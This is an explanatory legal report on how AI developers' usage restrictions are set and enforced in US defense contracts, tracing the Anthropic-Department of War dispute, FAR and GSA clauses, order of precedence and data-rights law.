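# Writing and enforcing AI usage restrictions in US defense contracts

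## Background: usage restrictions and how the Pentagon buys AI

A usage restriction is a contractual limit that an AI developer sets on what a customer may do with its model. Developers usually put these limits in an acceptable use policy, which the customer accepts along with the price and other terms. The policy matters little to most customers, because few businesses want to do what it prohibits. The US Department of Defense is a harder case because a military may want to use AI for autonomous targeting or mass surveillance, which a developer may want to exclude and the law may allow in some forms.

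The Department, which has called itself the Department of War ("DoW" in its documents) since September 2025, worked for more than a year under a policy that barred both. In fall 2025 it asked the developer, Anthropic, to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic would not lift all of them. The dispute led to two lawsuits and a supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that lets the Department exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. One of the lawsuits was still open in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

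### What an acceptable use policy does

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of those lawsuits, explains why the company writes such a policy. Claude, its family of language models, can give wrong answers and behave unpredictably, and people can misuse it. The policy sets out which uses the company judges to be worth those risks. Anthropic has never supplied a model to a customer without such a policy.

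The usage policy works alongside technical controls. According to an undisputed description in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic trains Claude to follow human intentions. On the commercial version, it also runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. While training and safeguards act on the model, the usage policy acts only on the customer, who promises not to use Claude for certain applications.

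Almost the only limit on the Department's use of Claude is its promise to follow Anthropic's usage policy. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but the tool cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court called the policy for Department work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see what the Department does with the model.

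The other kind of limit is the model's own behavior. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Users notice a refusal even if they have never read the contract, but a Claude Gov user might not notice when a use is one that only the policy forbids.

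The Department accepted usage restrictions on Claude and used the model under them, so it can agree to at least some limits. That history gives much less reassurance that anyone can enforce a restriction afterwards. Tillipman, who heads the government procurement law program at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that both agreement and enforcement depend on the structure of the deal, meaning who holds the contract, what legal form it takes and how the model reaches the person using it. Without knowing that structure, she adds, it is impossible to tell whether any announced "red line" is enforceable.

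### The vocabulary of defense purchasing

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR. It sets rules for officials and provides standard contract clauses, many of them non-negotiable, on matters such as payment, disputes and termination. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or DFARS, adds rules and clauses for the Department. A company that sells under these rules therefore writes only part of the contract it signs.

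A contracting officer, an official with delegated authority to make, change and end contracts, signs for the government. Promises from others in the Department, even an under secretary negotiating with a company's chief executive, generally do not bind it until an official with that authority puts them into the agreement.

The government also has powers that a private buyer would have to negotiate for. It can usually end a FAR contract for its own convenience, even if the company hasn't breached it, and pay only limited costs. In many contracts, it can also order changes to the work.

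The Department can avoid much of this by using an other-transaction (OT) agreement, which is available for research, prototypes and production that follows a successful prototype. The FAR does not apply, so the two sides negotiate most of the terms, within the limits of federal law. No standard FAR clause automatically displaces a developer's usage policy, but the developer also lacks the standard contractor protections unless the parties write them in.

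In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year prototype OT agreement with a ceiling value of $200 million, as Tillipman recounts. A ceiling value is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and the government does not promise to spend that much. The amount it has legally committed at a given time, called obligated funds, can be far below the ceiling.

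A developer may also have no contract with the Department for a particular use. The company that contracts directly with the government, called the prime contractor, can build another company's model into what it delivers. Claude reached classified networks partly this way, inside the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. The limits on Claude then have to pass through at least two agreements, one between Anthropic and the prime contractor and one between the prime contractor and the government, and the wording may differ between them.

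The last term is the software license, the owner's permission to use a program on stated conditions. Customers generally license software rather than buy the program itself, and an acceptable use policy is usually one of the license's conditions. Whether such a condition still applies when it conflicts with the government's own clauses depends on the type of contract.

### How the limits became a dispute

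US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The usage policy for the Department's work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

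The Department's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the restrictions in place. The $200 million agreement came later, and in August 2025 Anthropic arranged with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to offer Claude to all three branches of government. The court found that the Department had not treated the restrictions as a security risk during this period.

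The change came with GenAI.mil, the Department's own site for generative AI, which was built to give about 3 million personnel access to commercial models, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Anthropic says that talks about putting Claude on the site began in September 2025, and that the Department then insisted for the first time on being free to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Such a clause, called an any-lawful-use term, lets the government use an AI system for any purpose the law permits. It would also have covered the Department's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

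Starting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued by email and exchanged draft contract language. A court later released the emails. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concluded from them that the dispute was over guardrails, not access to the model.

### The memo of January 9, 2026

While those drafts were going back and forth, Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Department's bargaining position general policy in a six-page memo to the Pentagon's leadership, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Most of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

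Two sentences near the end concern usage restrictions. In one, Hegseth directed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The 180-day deadline was July 8, 2026. In the other, he wrote that the Department must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

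The order about contract language is narrower than the sentence about models. It concerns the contract's terms, so a developer could in principle sign an any-lawful-use term and still deliver a model that declines certain requests. The sentence about models is harder to satisfy that way. Tillipman reads it as covering technical guardrails and refusals as well as contract terms, since a model that declines a lawful military request because of its developer's policy is hardly free from usage policy constraints. That reading is reasonable, but Hegseth did not define "usage policy", and the term could have a narrower meaning.

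The order also does not distinguish new contracts from existing ones, or mention OT agreements, which the Department was using to obtain frontier models but which are not legally ordinary procurement contracts. Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026), government contracts lawyers at Covington, noted in early February in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that the Department had not published the new clause. They took the policy to mean that no usage constraints should remain beyond those in statute.

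### The two positions

The Department argues that the law should set the limits on its use of AI. In a speech on January 12, which Lee and colleagues quote, Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful systems that the Department employs securely and "within the laws governing the activities of the department". He said it would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". On this view, Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, commanders decide what it will do within those bounds, and suppliers have no say in either decision.

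Michael also raised an operational concern in a memo of March 2, a few days after Anthropic's public refusal. He objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" and said that Anthropic had wanted an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. His objection is easy to understand if a commander would have to call a vendor during an operation. Anthropic denies asking for an approval role. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from the usage policies themselves.

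Anthropic's reasons differ for the two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work but objected to mass domestic surveillance. He argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, for very large numbers of people. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law gives little protection, because the law does not prevent this kind of surveillance.

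The limit on weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei supported partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones, which select and engage targets with no human involved, might one day be vital to national defense. But he said current models were not reliable enough and the necessary oversight did not exist. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on research to improve reliability, but the Department had not accepted. In an email of January 15, he told Michael that the proposed guardrails came "from our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not a judgment of the Department's competence in running operations.

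The two sides agreed on more than their public statements might suggest. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions and may choose another supplier, and he offered several times to help move its work off Claude. They disagreed about whether a company that sells to the Department may prohibit lawful uses of its product.

On February 24 Amodei met Hegseth in person. According to an undisputed account by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead compel it to supply Claude without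 the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense.

Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the request. He said the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. He also said the company would keep its models available on its proposed terms for as long as the Department needed them, and would help with a handover if the Department wanted one.

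## Identifying the contract and the clauses that override vendor terms

The government obtained Claude through the Department's prototype agreement, GSA's government-wide offer and other companies' software. Each route had its own contract, so a usage policy that binds the government under one contract may be missing from another. Anyone judging whether a limit applies therefore has to find the contract that covers the user and check whether other clauses in it cancel the limit.

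### Four routes under the FAR

In *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology), Tillipman describes the common ways the government buys AI. Four of them fall under the FAR and differ mainly in whose paperwork the parties start from.

Most purchases take the commercial route under Part 12 of the FAR, which covers products that a company already sells on the open market. The government buys these products on roughly the terms that other customers get, starting from the vendor's standard license and acceptable use policy. An agency can ask for wider rights, but the vendor has to agree and often wants more money for them. Part 12 also limits the agency's power to impose requirements that are not customary in the market. Tillipman argues that a usage restriction on this route is simply what the government gets when it buys a commercial product on commercial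 terms.

Defense officials have worked under a similar restraint. Under DFARS text that the Department of Defense (2024) published before the recent overhaul of the rules, a contracting officer could add FAR or DFARS clauses to a commercial purchase only if the regulations required them or they matched customary commercial practice. The restriction goes back to a 2016 statute. An official could still negotiate a special term with a willing vendor, but needed a regulation to support any clause the official wanted to insist on.

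Many agencies switch on an AI feature, such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini, in software they already have under an enterprise agreement, rather than buying a model separately. The base agreement then governs the feature. To change the AI terms, the agency would have to reopen the whole agreement, so the software company's commercial terms usually stay, which benefits that company. An outside developer whose model runs inside the feature is in a weaker position, because its usage policy binds the agency only if the software company has included the policy in its own terms.

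GSA runs another large channel, the Multiple Award Schedule, under which it negotiates long-term master contracts with vendors. Agencies across the government, including defense agencies, place orders under these contracts and have little authority to change the terms. If the master contract includes the vendor's usage policy, a single agency generally cannot override it. This protects a developer from pressure by any one agency, but GSA can change the terms for every agency with one amendment to the master contract.

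Part 15 of the FAR covers negotiated contracts, in which the government writes a solicitation and bargains over the details. It gives an agency the most room to ask for its own terms on usage, data and oversight. It has no presumption in favor of the vendor's license, so a developer that wants a limit has to negotiate for it. Part 15 is also slow and requires a lot of procedure. Tillipman writes that agencies often avoid it for AI, and the Department's leadership has told its buyers to prefer fast commercial purchases.

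These routes can overlap. An enterprise license can be a Schedule order, and an agency can use Part 15 procedures to buy a commercial product under Part 12 terms. The cover form, the list of clauses and the contract number are better evidence of the route than an announcement of the deal.

### Order of precedence

Even when a usage policy is part of the contract, another part can override it. Government contracts consist of many documents written by different people, and some of them conflict. The order-of-precedence clause ranks the documents, and when two conflict, the higher-ranked one prevails.

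For commercial purchases, the ranking is in FAR 52.212-4, the standard terms for commercial products and services. In the version agencies used before the overhaul, the schedule of supplies and services came first. This schedule lists what the government is buying and at what price, and is unrelated to the GSA Schedule. Next came the clause's own paragraphs on disputes, payment and a few other subjects, and then the clauses that carry out statutes and executive orders. Software license agreements came fourth, among the addenda.

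Suppose a vendor's policy prohibits bulk analysis of Americans' location data. A schedule that lists a language-model subscription for 5,000 users does not conflict with the policy, so the prohibition stands. But if the schedule lists a tool for analyzing any data the agency lawfully holds, the two documents are inconsistent and the schedule prevails. The prohibition is still in the attached license, so someone who reads only the license will think it applies.

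Under other paragraphs of FAR 52.212-4, changes to the contract need the written agreement of both parties, so an agency cannot widen its permissions on its own after signing. But the government can terminate for convenience, and the vendor must keep performing while a dispute is pending, so it cannot stop work just because it believes the agency has broken its usage policy.

The version of the clause matters because the government has been rewriting the FAR since 2025. An executive order that year called for the regulation to contain only what statute requires or what is essential to sound procurement. Agencies have put new text into effect part by part through class deviations, which are approved departures from the regulation for a whole category of contracts. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* is one example. A signed contract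 normally keeps its old clauses until the parties modify it. Two offices using the same model may therefore have different versions of the same clause, so each has to check its own contract to see which terms take precedence.

### GSA's rule on commercial supplier agreements

GSA has its own version of the commercial terms, numbered 552.212-4 in the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR). In 2018 it added paragraph (w), which covers terms that the government will not honor in commercial supplier agreements (GSA's name for a vendor's license, terms of service or similar document). Paragraph (w) applies to defense orders under GSA contracts, but not to a commercial contract that the Department signs directly with a vendor.

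The paragraph works by inserting GSA's language into the vendor's own agreement and giving that language priority over anything inconsistent. It does not touch a prohibition on a particular use. It takes away most of what a vendor would ordinarily do about a breach:

- The vendor may not revoke, suspend or terminate the government's rights on its own, except as the contract allows. If it thinks the agency is in breach, it must bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, the statute for disputes over federal contracts, and keep performing in the meantime.
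- The vendor cannot force the government into binding arbitration unless agency guidance specifically authorizes it, and it can get an injunction against the government only where a statute explicitly provides for one.
- The vendor may update its terms after award only if the change is not material. A change that significantly alters the government's rights needs a modification that both sides sign.

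A vendor may close an ordinary commercial customer's account the same day the customer breaks a usage policy, but an agency ordering through GSA would keep its access, perhaps for years, while the vendor's claim went forward. The agency would still be obliged to follow the policy, but the vendor couldn't use its quickest means of enforcement, which is cutting off access.

The restriction on updates matters more for AI than for most software, because developers revise their usage policies as they learn what their models can do. If a developer finds a dangerous capability six months after award and prohibits its use, the new prohibition probably does not bind an agency that could use the capability under the old policy, unless the agency signs the change.

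A right to suspend service that appears only in the vendor's license has no effect against the government. But because paragraph (w) includes the words "except as allowed by this contract," it does not prohibit the vendor from using that right if GSA agrees to put it in the contract itself. A developer that wants this right should therefore negotiate it with the contracting officer before award, although GSA has little reason to agree for a product it can buy elsewhere.

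### When courts supply a missing clause

Leaving an unwelcome clause out of a contract does not always protect a developer from it. Under what government-contracts lawyers call the *Christian* doctrine, a court can read a clause required by regulation into a contract that omits it. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had cancelled a housing project at Fort Polk, Louisiana, under a contract with no termination-for-convenience clause. Without that clause, the cancellation looked like a breach, and the contractor's side could claim its expected profits. The Court of Claims held that the procurement regulations had the force of law and required the clause, so it read the contract as though the clause were there and rejected the claim for lost profits.

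The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal contract disputes, has limited the doctrine to omitted clauses that both are mandatory and express "a significant or deeply ingrained strand of public procurement policy".

*K-Con, Inc. v. Secretary of the Army* (2018) shows the risk of relying on a contract's form to identify its terms. K-Con agreed to supply two prefabricated buildings under contracts that the Army issued on the standard form for commercial items. The contracts did not mention the performance and payment bonds that federal construction contracts require. When the Army asked for bonds, K-Con argued that it had not agreed to provide them. The Federal Circuit decided that these were construction contracts despite the form, and read the bonding requirements into both.

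The clearest risk to a usage limit is that a court will read in a termination or disputes clause that the parties left out, at least where regulations make that clause mandatory. A court is much less likely to read in an any-lawful-use term. The Hegseth memo directed officials to put such language into contracts, but it is not a regulation that prescribes a clause. Even with such a regulation, the government would have to show that the policy behind it is either deeply ingrained or significant. The first would be hard to show for a policy that dates from 2026 and that the government did not apply to its own earlier purchases of Claude, but the government could argue that the policy is significant even though it is new. The better view is that an any-lawful-use term must appear in the contract to override a vendor's limit.

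### GSA's AI clause

On March 6, 2026, a week after Hegseth's deadline to Anthropic, GSA released a draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, that would have put such a term into its contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required the contractor to grant an irrevocable license to use its system for "any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. It would also have prohibited the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company behind the model.

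GSA gave the draft clause priority over vendor terms in two ways. It treated the clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which comes first in the order of precedence in 552.212-4. It also added a rule that the clause would control in any conflict with the policies or commercial agreements of the contractor or the service provider. "Service provider" included a model developer with no government contract of its own, and the contractor would have been responsible for that developer's compliance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concluded that limits on lawful government use in a vendor's standard terms would likely be ineffective.

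The draft was less absolute in two places. GSA stated that the rule against refusals did not require a contractor to retrain a model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A refusal that came from training might therefore have been allowed, but the contractor would have had to remove a separate filter that enforced the developer's policy. The parties to an individual order could also agree to revise the license paragraph, so a developer could in theory have restored its limit one order at a time with a sympathetic agency. The Department was unlikely to agree, since Hegseth had just told his officials to do the opposite.

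Industry objected at once, only partly because of the usage limits. Companies complained about the draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components, the unlimited license and GSA's use of an informal process, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA had released the clause with a routine update to Schedule contracts. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), it planned to add the clause to all new and existing Schedule contracts through a mass modification. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, wanted GSA to exempt incidental and supporting uses of AI and to consider adding the clause order by order. *GSA Delays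 Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the draft did not mention vendors' standard license agreements, which Schedule contracts typically include.

GSA extended the comment period, postponed the clause and published a revised version on June 17. The revision removed the any-lawful-purpose license and the rule against refusals. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the replacement license, which was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. The license covered only the model's commercially available features, "unless specified otherwise".

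With that change, the description of the work determines which uses are permitted. If an order is for drafting and summarizing logistics reports, the license covers that and the developer's prohibition on surveillance is irrelevant. If the order describes the work as support for all lawful missions of the agency, the June license is nearly as broad as the March one. The final three words would also let an order specify more. A developer selling under the June wording would have to read each statement of work, which describes what the contractor is to provide, as carefully as it reads the license.

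GSA's June version was stricter than its March draft in some ways. The parties to an order could no longer revise the main paragraphs by agreement, and any adjustment needed the contracting officer's written authorization. GSA also tightened its "unbiased AI" rules, which derive from a 2025 executive order and require models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The March draft asked for commercial efforts to comply, but the June version required contractors to ensure compliance. Pullin and colleagues warned that this had practical consequences for companies whose AI suppliers build in content moderation or safety policies. An official who disliked a refusal could still have called it bias, even though the rule against refusals was gone.

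Comments on the revision were milder about the license. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower grant but still found some obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to revise the allocation of ownership and licensing rights again. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

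GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, effective October 19, 2026. Contracting officers could use it immediately in new contracts and add it to existing ones at their discretion, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). However, the vendor would normally have to sign such a change to a commercial contract. The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, for which GSA has given no dates. GSA planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts in a November 6 update, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

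The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting contractor policies, terms of service and click-through agreements. Because it overrides only terms that conflict with it, its effect on a usage limit depends on how much the license grants. The changes that Will reports GSA made after June do not include restoring the any-lawful-purpose license. The neutrality rule is softer, requiring "reasonable efforts" instead of imposing a duty to ensure compliance. The government may suspend its use of a model at any time, but the vendor has no matching right. The June draft had allowed the government to suspend use only until the contractor fixed a performance problem.

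Reactions were mostly relieved. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language, but the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, told Will that parts of the clause could still hamper companies that want to sell to the government. The clause matters to Anthropic in particular because GSA expanded its agreement with the company on October 27. Agencies now get 40 percent off usage-based prices for Claude, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

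### The Department's missing clause

Hegseth's memo concerns the Department's own contracts, so GSA's clause does not implement it. The Department does not appear to have published a standard any-lawful-use clause by the July 8, 2026 deadline or in the five months since. It may be using unpublished language in individual contracts, and it has negotiated "all lawful purposes" wording, as in its agreement with OpenAI.

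The Department has shown that it can issue standard AI language. On October 20, John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy office, sent acquisition leaders a memo with three templates for carrying out the White House's neutrality rules. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the templates as a form for choosing transparency requirements, wording for solicitations, and contract language for the statement of work. Compliance with the White House rules is mandatory, but each part of the Department may adapt the wording. Harper does not mention an any-lawful-use term in the memo.

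If the Department handles lawful use in the same way, the term may appear in a statement of work but not in the list of numbered clauses, so a vendor's lawyer who checks only the list would miss it. Its legal weight would also depend on where the contracting officer put it. Under the pre-overhaul ranking for commercial purchases, the term would prevail over the software license if it were in the schedule of supplies and services, but would rank below the license if it were in an ordinary attachment.

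The lack of a published clause gives developers some protection for now. In a commercial purchase, an official who wants such a term has to persuade the vendor to accept it, and if the contract omits it, a court has no regulation that would justify reading it in. A DFARS rule or a class deviation would change that for new contracts, because contracting officers would have to include the clause and a developer could only accept it or decline the sale. Adding the clause to an existing commercial contract would still require the developer's signature, but a company that hopes for a renewal may find it hard to refuse.

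| Route | Terms that apply by default | Who can override them | How the loss shows in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | The vendor's license and usage policy, under the ranking in FAR 52.212-4 | Both parties in writing; the government alone, for new contracts, if a regulation makes a clause mandatory | The schedule of supplies and services describes a use that the attached policy prohibits |
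| Add-on to an enterprise license | The software company's base agreement | The software company and the agency, usually by reopening the whole agreement | The base agreement omits the model developer's usage policy or includes a weaker version |
| Order under a GSA Schedule | The master contract that GSA negotiated, including any vendor policy it accepted | GSA, through a modification that the vendor accepts; the ordering agency has little authority | Paragraph (w) removes the vendor's right to suspend; a later modification adds 552.239-7001; the order describes the work very broadly |
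| Negotiated contract (FAR Part 15) | The government's solicitation and standard clauses, plus whatever the vendor wins in negotiation | Both parties in writing; a court, if the contract omits a mandatory clause that meets the *Christian* test | The usage policy is absent, or a higher-ranking document permits all lawful uses |

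## What data-rights law says about limiting government use

Data rights, which are the government's rights to use, copy and disclose a contractor's technical data and software, determine how far a software license can limit the government. The Department and its suppliers have argued over these rights for decades, often about repairs. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article for lawyers who advise AI companies, quotes a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found that the Army and the Air Force had trouble changing their maintenance plans for some equipment, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, because they lacked rights to the technical data. If a service isn't allowed to show a drawing to another repair shop, it has to keep paying the original manufacturer.

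Because of this history, the rules deal mainly with who may see, copy and modify a supplier's work, and hardly at all with what the government may use it for. The current text is in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, which replaced the old DFARS Part 227 on February 1, 2026.

### Software developed for the government

The DFARS has separate rules for commercial software. For noncommercial software and data, the government gets one of four standard licenses, generally depending on who funded development. The parties can also negotiate their own license.

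| License | When it applies | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Government money paid for all the development | Use, change and release the work for any purpose, and let others do the same |
| Government-purpose rights | Government and private money both paid for it | Use it freely inside the government, and release it outside only for government purposes; the rights normally become unlimited after five years |
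| Limited rights (technical data only) | Private money paid for everything | Use it inside the government, but not for manufacturing; release it outside only in a few cases, such as emergency repairs |
| Restricted rights (software only) | Private money paid for everything | Run the program on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it; give contractors access only for listed tasks |
| Specifically negotiated rights | The parties agree to change the standard license | Whatever the negotiated license lists |

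Officials apply the funding test to the smallest practicable part of a program. If investors paid for a base model and the Department paid for a separate module that identifies vehicles in drone footage, the Department could have unlimited rights in the module and only restricted rights in the model. Overhead counts as private money, so a company can charge development to its general research costs and still claim that the software was privately funded.

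None of the four standard licenses limits the military purposes for which the government may use the software. Even government-purpose rights don't limit them, because the Department of War defines a government purpose as any activity in which the US government is a party. The standard licenses do prohibit two purposes, manufacturing from limited-rights data and commercial use of government-purpose data, and both prohibitions protect the supplier's sales.

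A developer that builds a custom model under these rules therefore starts with a standard license that is irrevocable and has no usage limits, and it would have to negotiate for any limit. Officials may accept narrower rights in return for something else of value, but they cannot agree to a copyright license that gives the government less than restricted rights. Restricted rights do not ban any military purpose, so a cautious contracting officer could conclude that the rules forbid such a ban.

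The developer could offer the Department wider rights than the standard license provides in exchange for a usage limit, if the contracting officer thinks the rules allow such a limit. Restricted rights allow a program to run on one computer at a time, without sharing among terminals or processors unless the contract permits it. A large language model runs on many processors and serves many people at once, so the Department would need the wider rights, and the developer has no obligation to grant them.

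### Commercial software and the vendor's license

Software is commercial if people developed it or regularly use it for nongovernmental purposes and a company has sold, licensed or offered it to the public. A version that needs only minor modification for the government also counts. The ordinary Claude clearly qualifies. Claude Gov's status is less certain because Anthropic built it for national security customers, and it could depend on whether the changes were minor.

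Whether software is classified as commercial matters a great deal to a usage limit, because the government's rights in commercial software depend on the license under which it obtained the software, not on who paid for the development. No standard DFARS clause adds to those rights. Officials must use the license that the vendor customarily gives the public unless it conflicts with federal procurement law or does not meet users' needs. If they want more rights, they have to negotiate for them, and the agreement must list the additional rights.

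The commercial software rules do not limit a license to terms about copies or users, so if a vendor's customary license prohibits mass surveillance, the Department does not acquire a right to use the software for that purpose. This is the best support that data-rights law gives a developer.

The license can bind the government even if nobody in the government read it before buying. In *CiyaSoft Corporation* (2018), the Army had bought single-use licenses for software that translated between English and Afghan languages. The contract did not set out the license terms. CiyaSoft supplied them with the software, and the contracting officer had neither negotiated nor seen them. The company later accused the Army of exceeding the license. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears appeals from defense contracting officers' decisions, held that unread terms could bind the government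 if the vendor customarily gave them to other buyers and they did not violate federal law.

The requirement that the terms be customary limits the case's usefulness to AI developers. Anthropic's policy for the Department's work differed from its commercial policy, so the company could not simply argue that the Department had received the same terms as everyone else. A developer with a special military policy should put that policy in the signed contract.

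The DFARS rules on commercial software also do not cover software the Department orders under a GSA Schedule contract. For those orders, a developer has to rely on the Schedule contract's terms and the general FAR rules.

### Whether the Department can insist on any lawful use

The Department's acquisition office put a new DFARS rule into effect 23 days after Hegseth ordered any-lawful-use language into the Department's AI contracts, and the rule may conflict with his order. It bars officials from requiring companies to give the government rights to use commercial software "except for a transfer of rights mutually agreed upon". The rule defines "contractor" to include suppliers at every tier, so it also protects a developer whose model is inside another company's product.

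The argument that an any-lawful-use term conflicts with the rule starts with the word "use", which is on the rule's list of rights that officials may not demand. A license that prohibits autonomous targeting withholds part of the right to use the software, and the any-lawful-use term would transfer that part to the government. If officials put the term in every solicitation and reject every vendor that deletes it, they are requiring the transfer. The winning vendor's signature alone would not show mutual agreement, because every contractor signs its contract, and the rule would protect nobody if signing were enough.

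The Department can reply that it is only choosing what to buy. It does not have to accept a customary license that fails to meet users' needs, and the military can decide that it needs software for all its lawful missions. A vendor that refuses loses the sale but keeps all its rights. The Department could also argue that the rule is about intellectual property, whereas a usage policy is a promise about conduct.

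The last argument is the weakest, since the rule lists the right to use software separately from the rights to copy and modify it. The argument from need is much stronger, but only for some purchases. An office that plans intelligence operations can explain why a surveillance ban would interfere with its work, but that would be hard for an office that wants a model to summarize maintenance records. Hegseth's order covers both kinds of purchase. A requirement that an office justifies by its own mission would probably survive a challenge, but putting the same term in every contract, with no room to negotiate, looks inconsistent with the rule.

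A company would normally have to bring that challenge before the deadline for offers. If it waited until it had lost the competition, a court would probably hold that it had waived the objection. Few companies would want to begin a relationship with the Department by challenging its terms, and a win might only get them a better explanation of why the Department needs the term.

The rule also has gaps that matter for AI:

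- It does not apply to OT agreements, which are outside the DFARS, or to orders under a GSA Schedule.
- For noncommercial software, officials may insist on the standard licenses. Since those have no usage limits, the Department can demand use for any lawful purpose within them without asking for anything extra.
- Hegseth's order is about contracts for "AI services". If the Department sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers and never receives the software, it could argue that it has bought a service and that the software rule does not apply.

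The Department could probably also weaken the software rule through another class deviation, because Congress has protected contractors' rights in technical data by statute, but the DFARS definition of technical data excludes software. The Department would still have to follow the laws that favor buying commercial products on commercial terms.

In August 2025, before its dispute with Anthropic, the Department published *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, a supplement to its general guidebook on intellectual property. According to Trope, the guide helps contracting officers obtain the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system throughout its life. The Department wants to make changes without depending on the original developer, and to check that new training data has not made a model worse. Trope thinks the strategy was coherent, but that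 the Department undermined it within months by trying to get its way with Anthropic through threats and punishment.

The guide's concern with upgrades also matters for usage limits, because someone who can retrain a model can also train it to stop refusing certain requests. A developer that licenses the Department to modify its model, perhaps to keep it up to date, may give up its technical limits even though its contractual ones stay in place. To keep both, the developer needs a license that states which modifications are permitted.

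### Restrictions on disclosure

Suppliers mark their technical data to show what the government may do with it. The Department of War tells officials to presume they can release unmarked data freely. A supplier that forgot the marking generally has six months to ask permission to add it. Two Federal Circuit cases concern how much a marking can protect, but neither involved damages.

In *Boeing Co. v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2020), Boeing had delivered data for an F-15 electronic warfare system. The government had unlimited rights in the data, but Boeing still owned it and added a notice restricting its use by third parties who had no permission from Boeing or the government. The Air Force rejected the notice because the DFARS did not authorize that marking. The Federal Circuit held that the DFARS restricted only markings that limited the government's own rights, so Boeing could use a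 notice that restricted only third parties. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether Boeing's wording also limited the government's rights.

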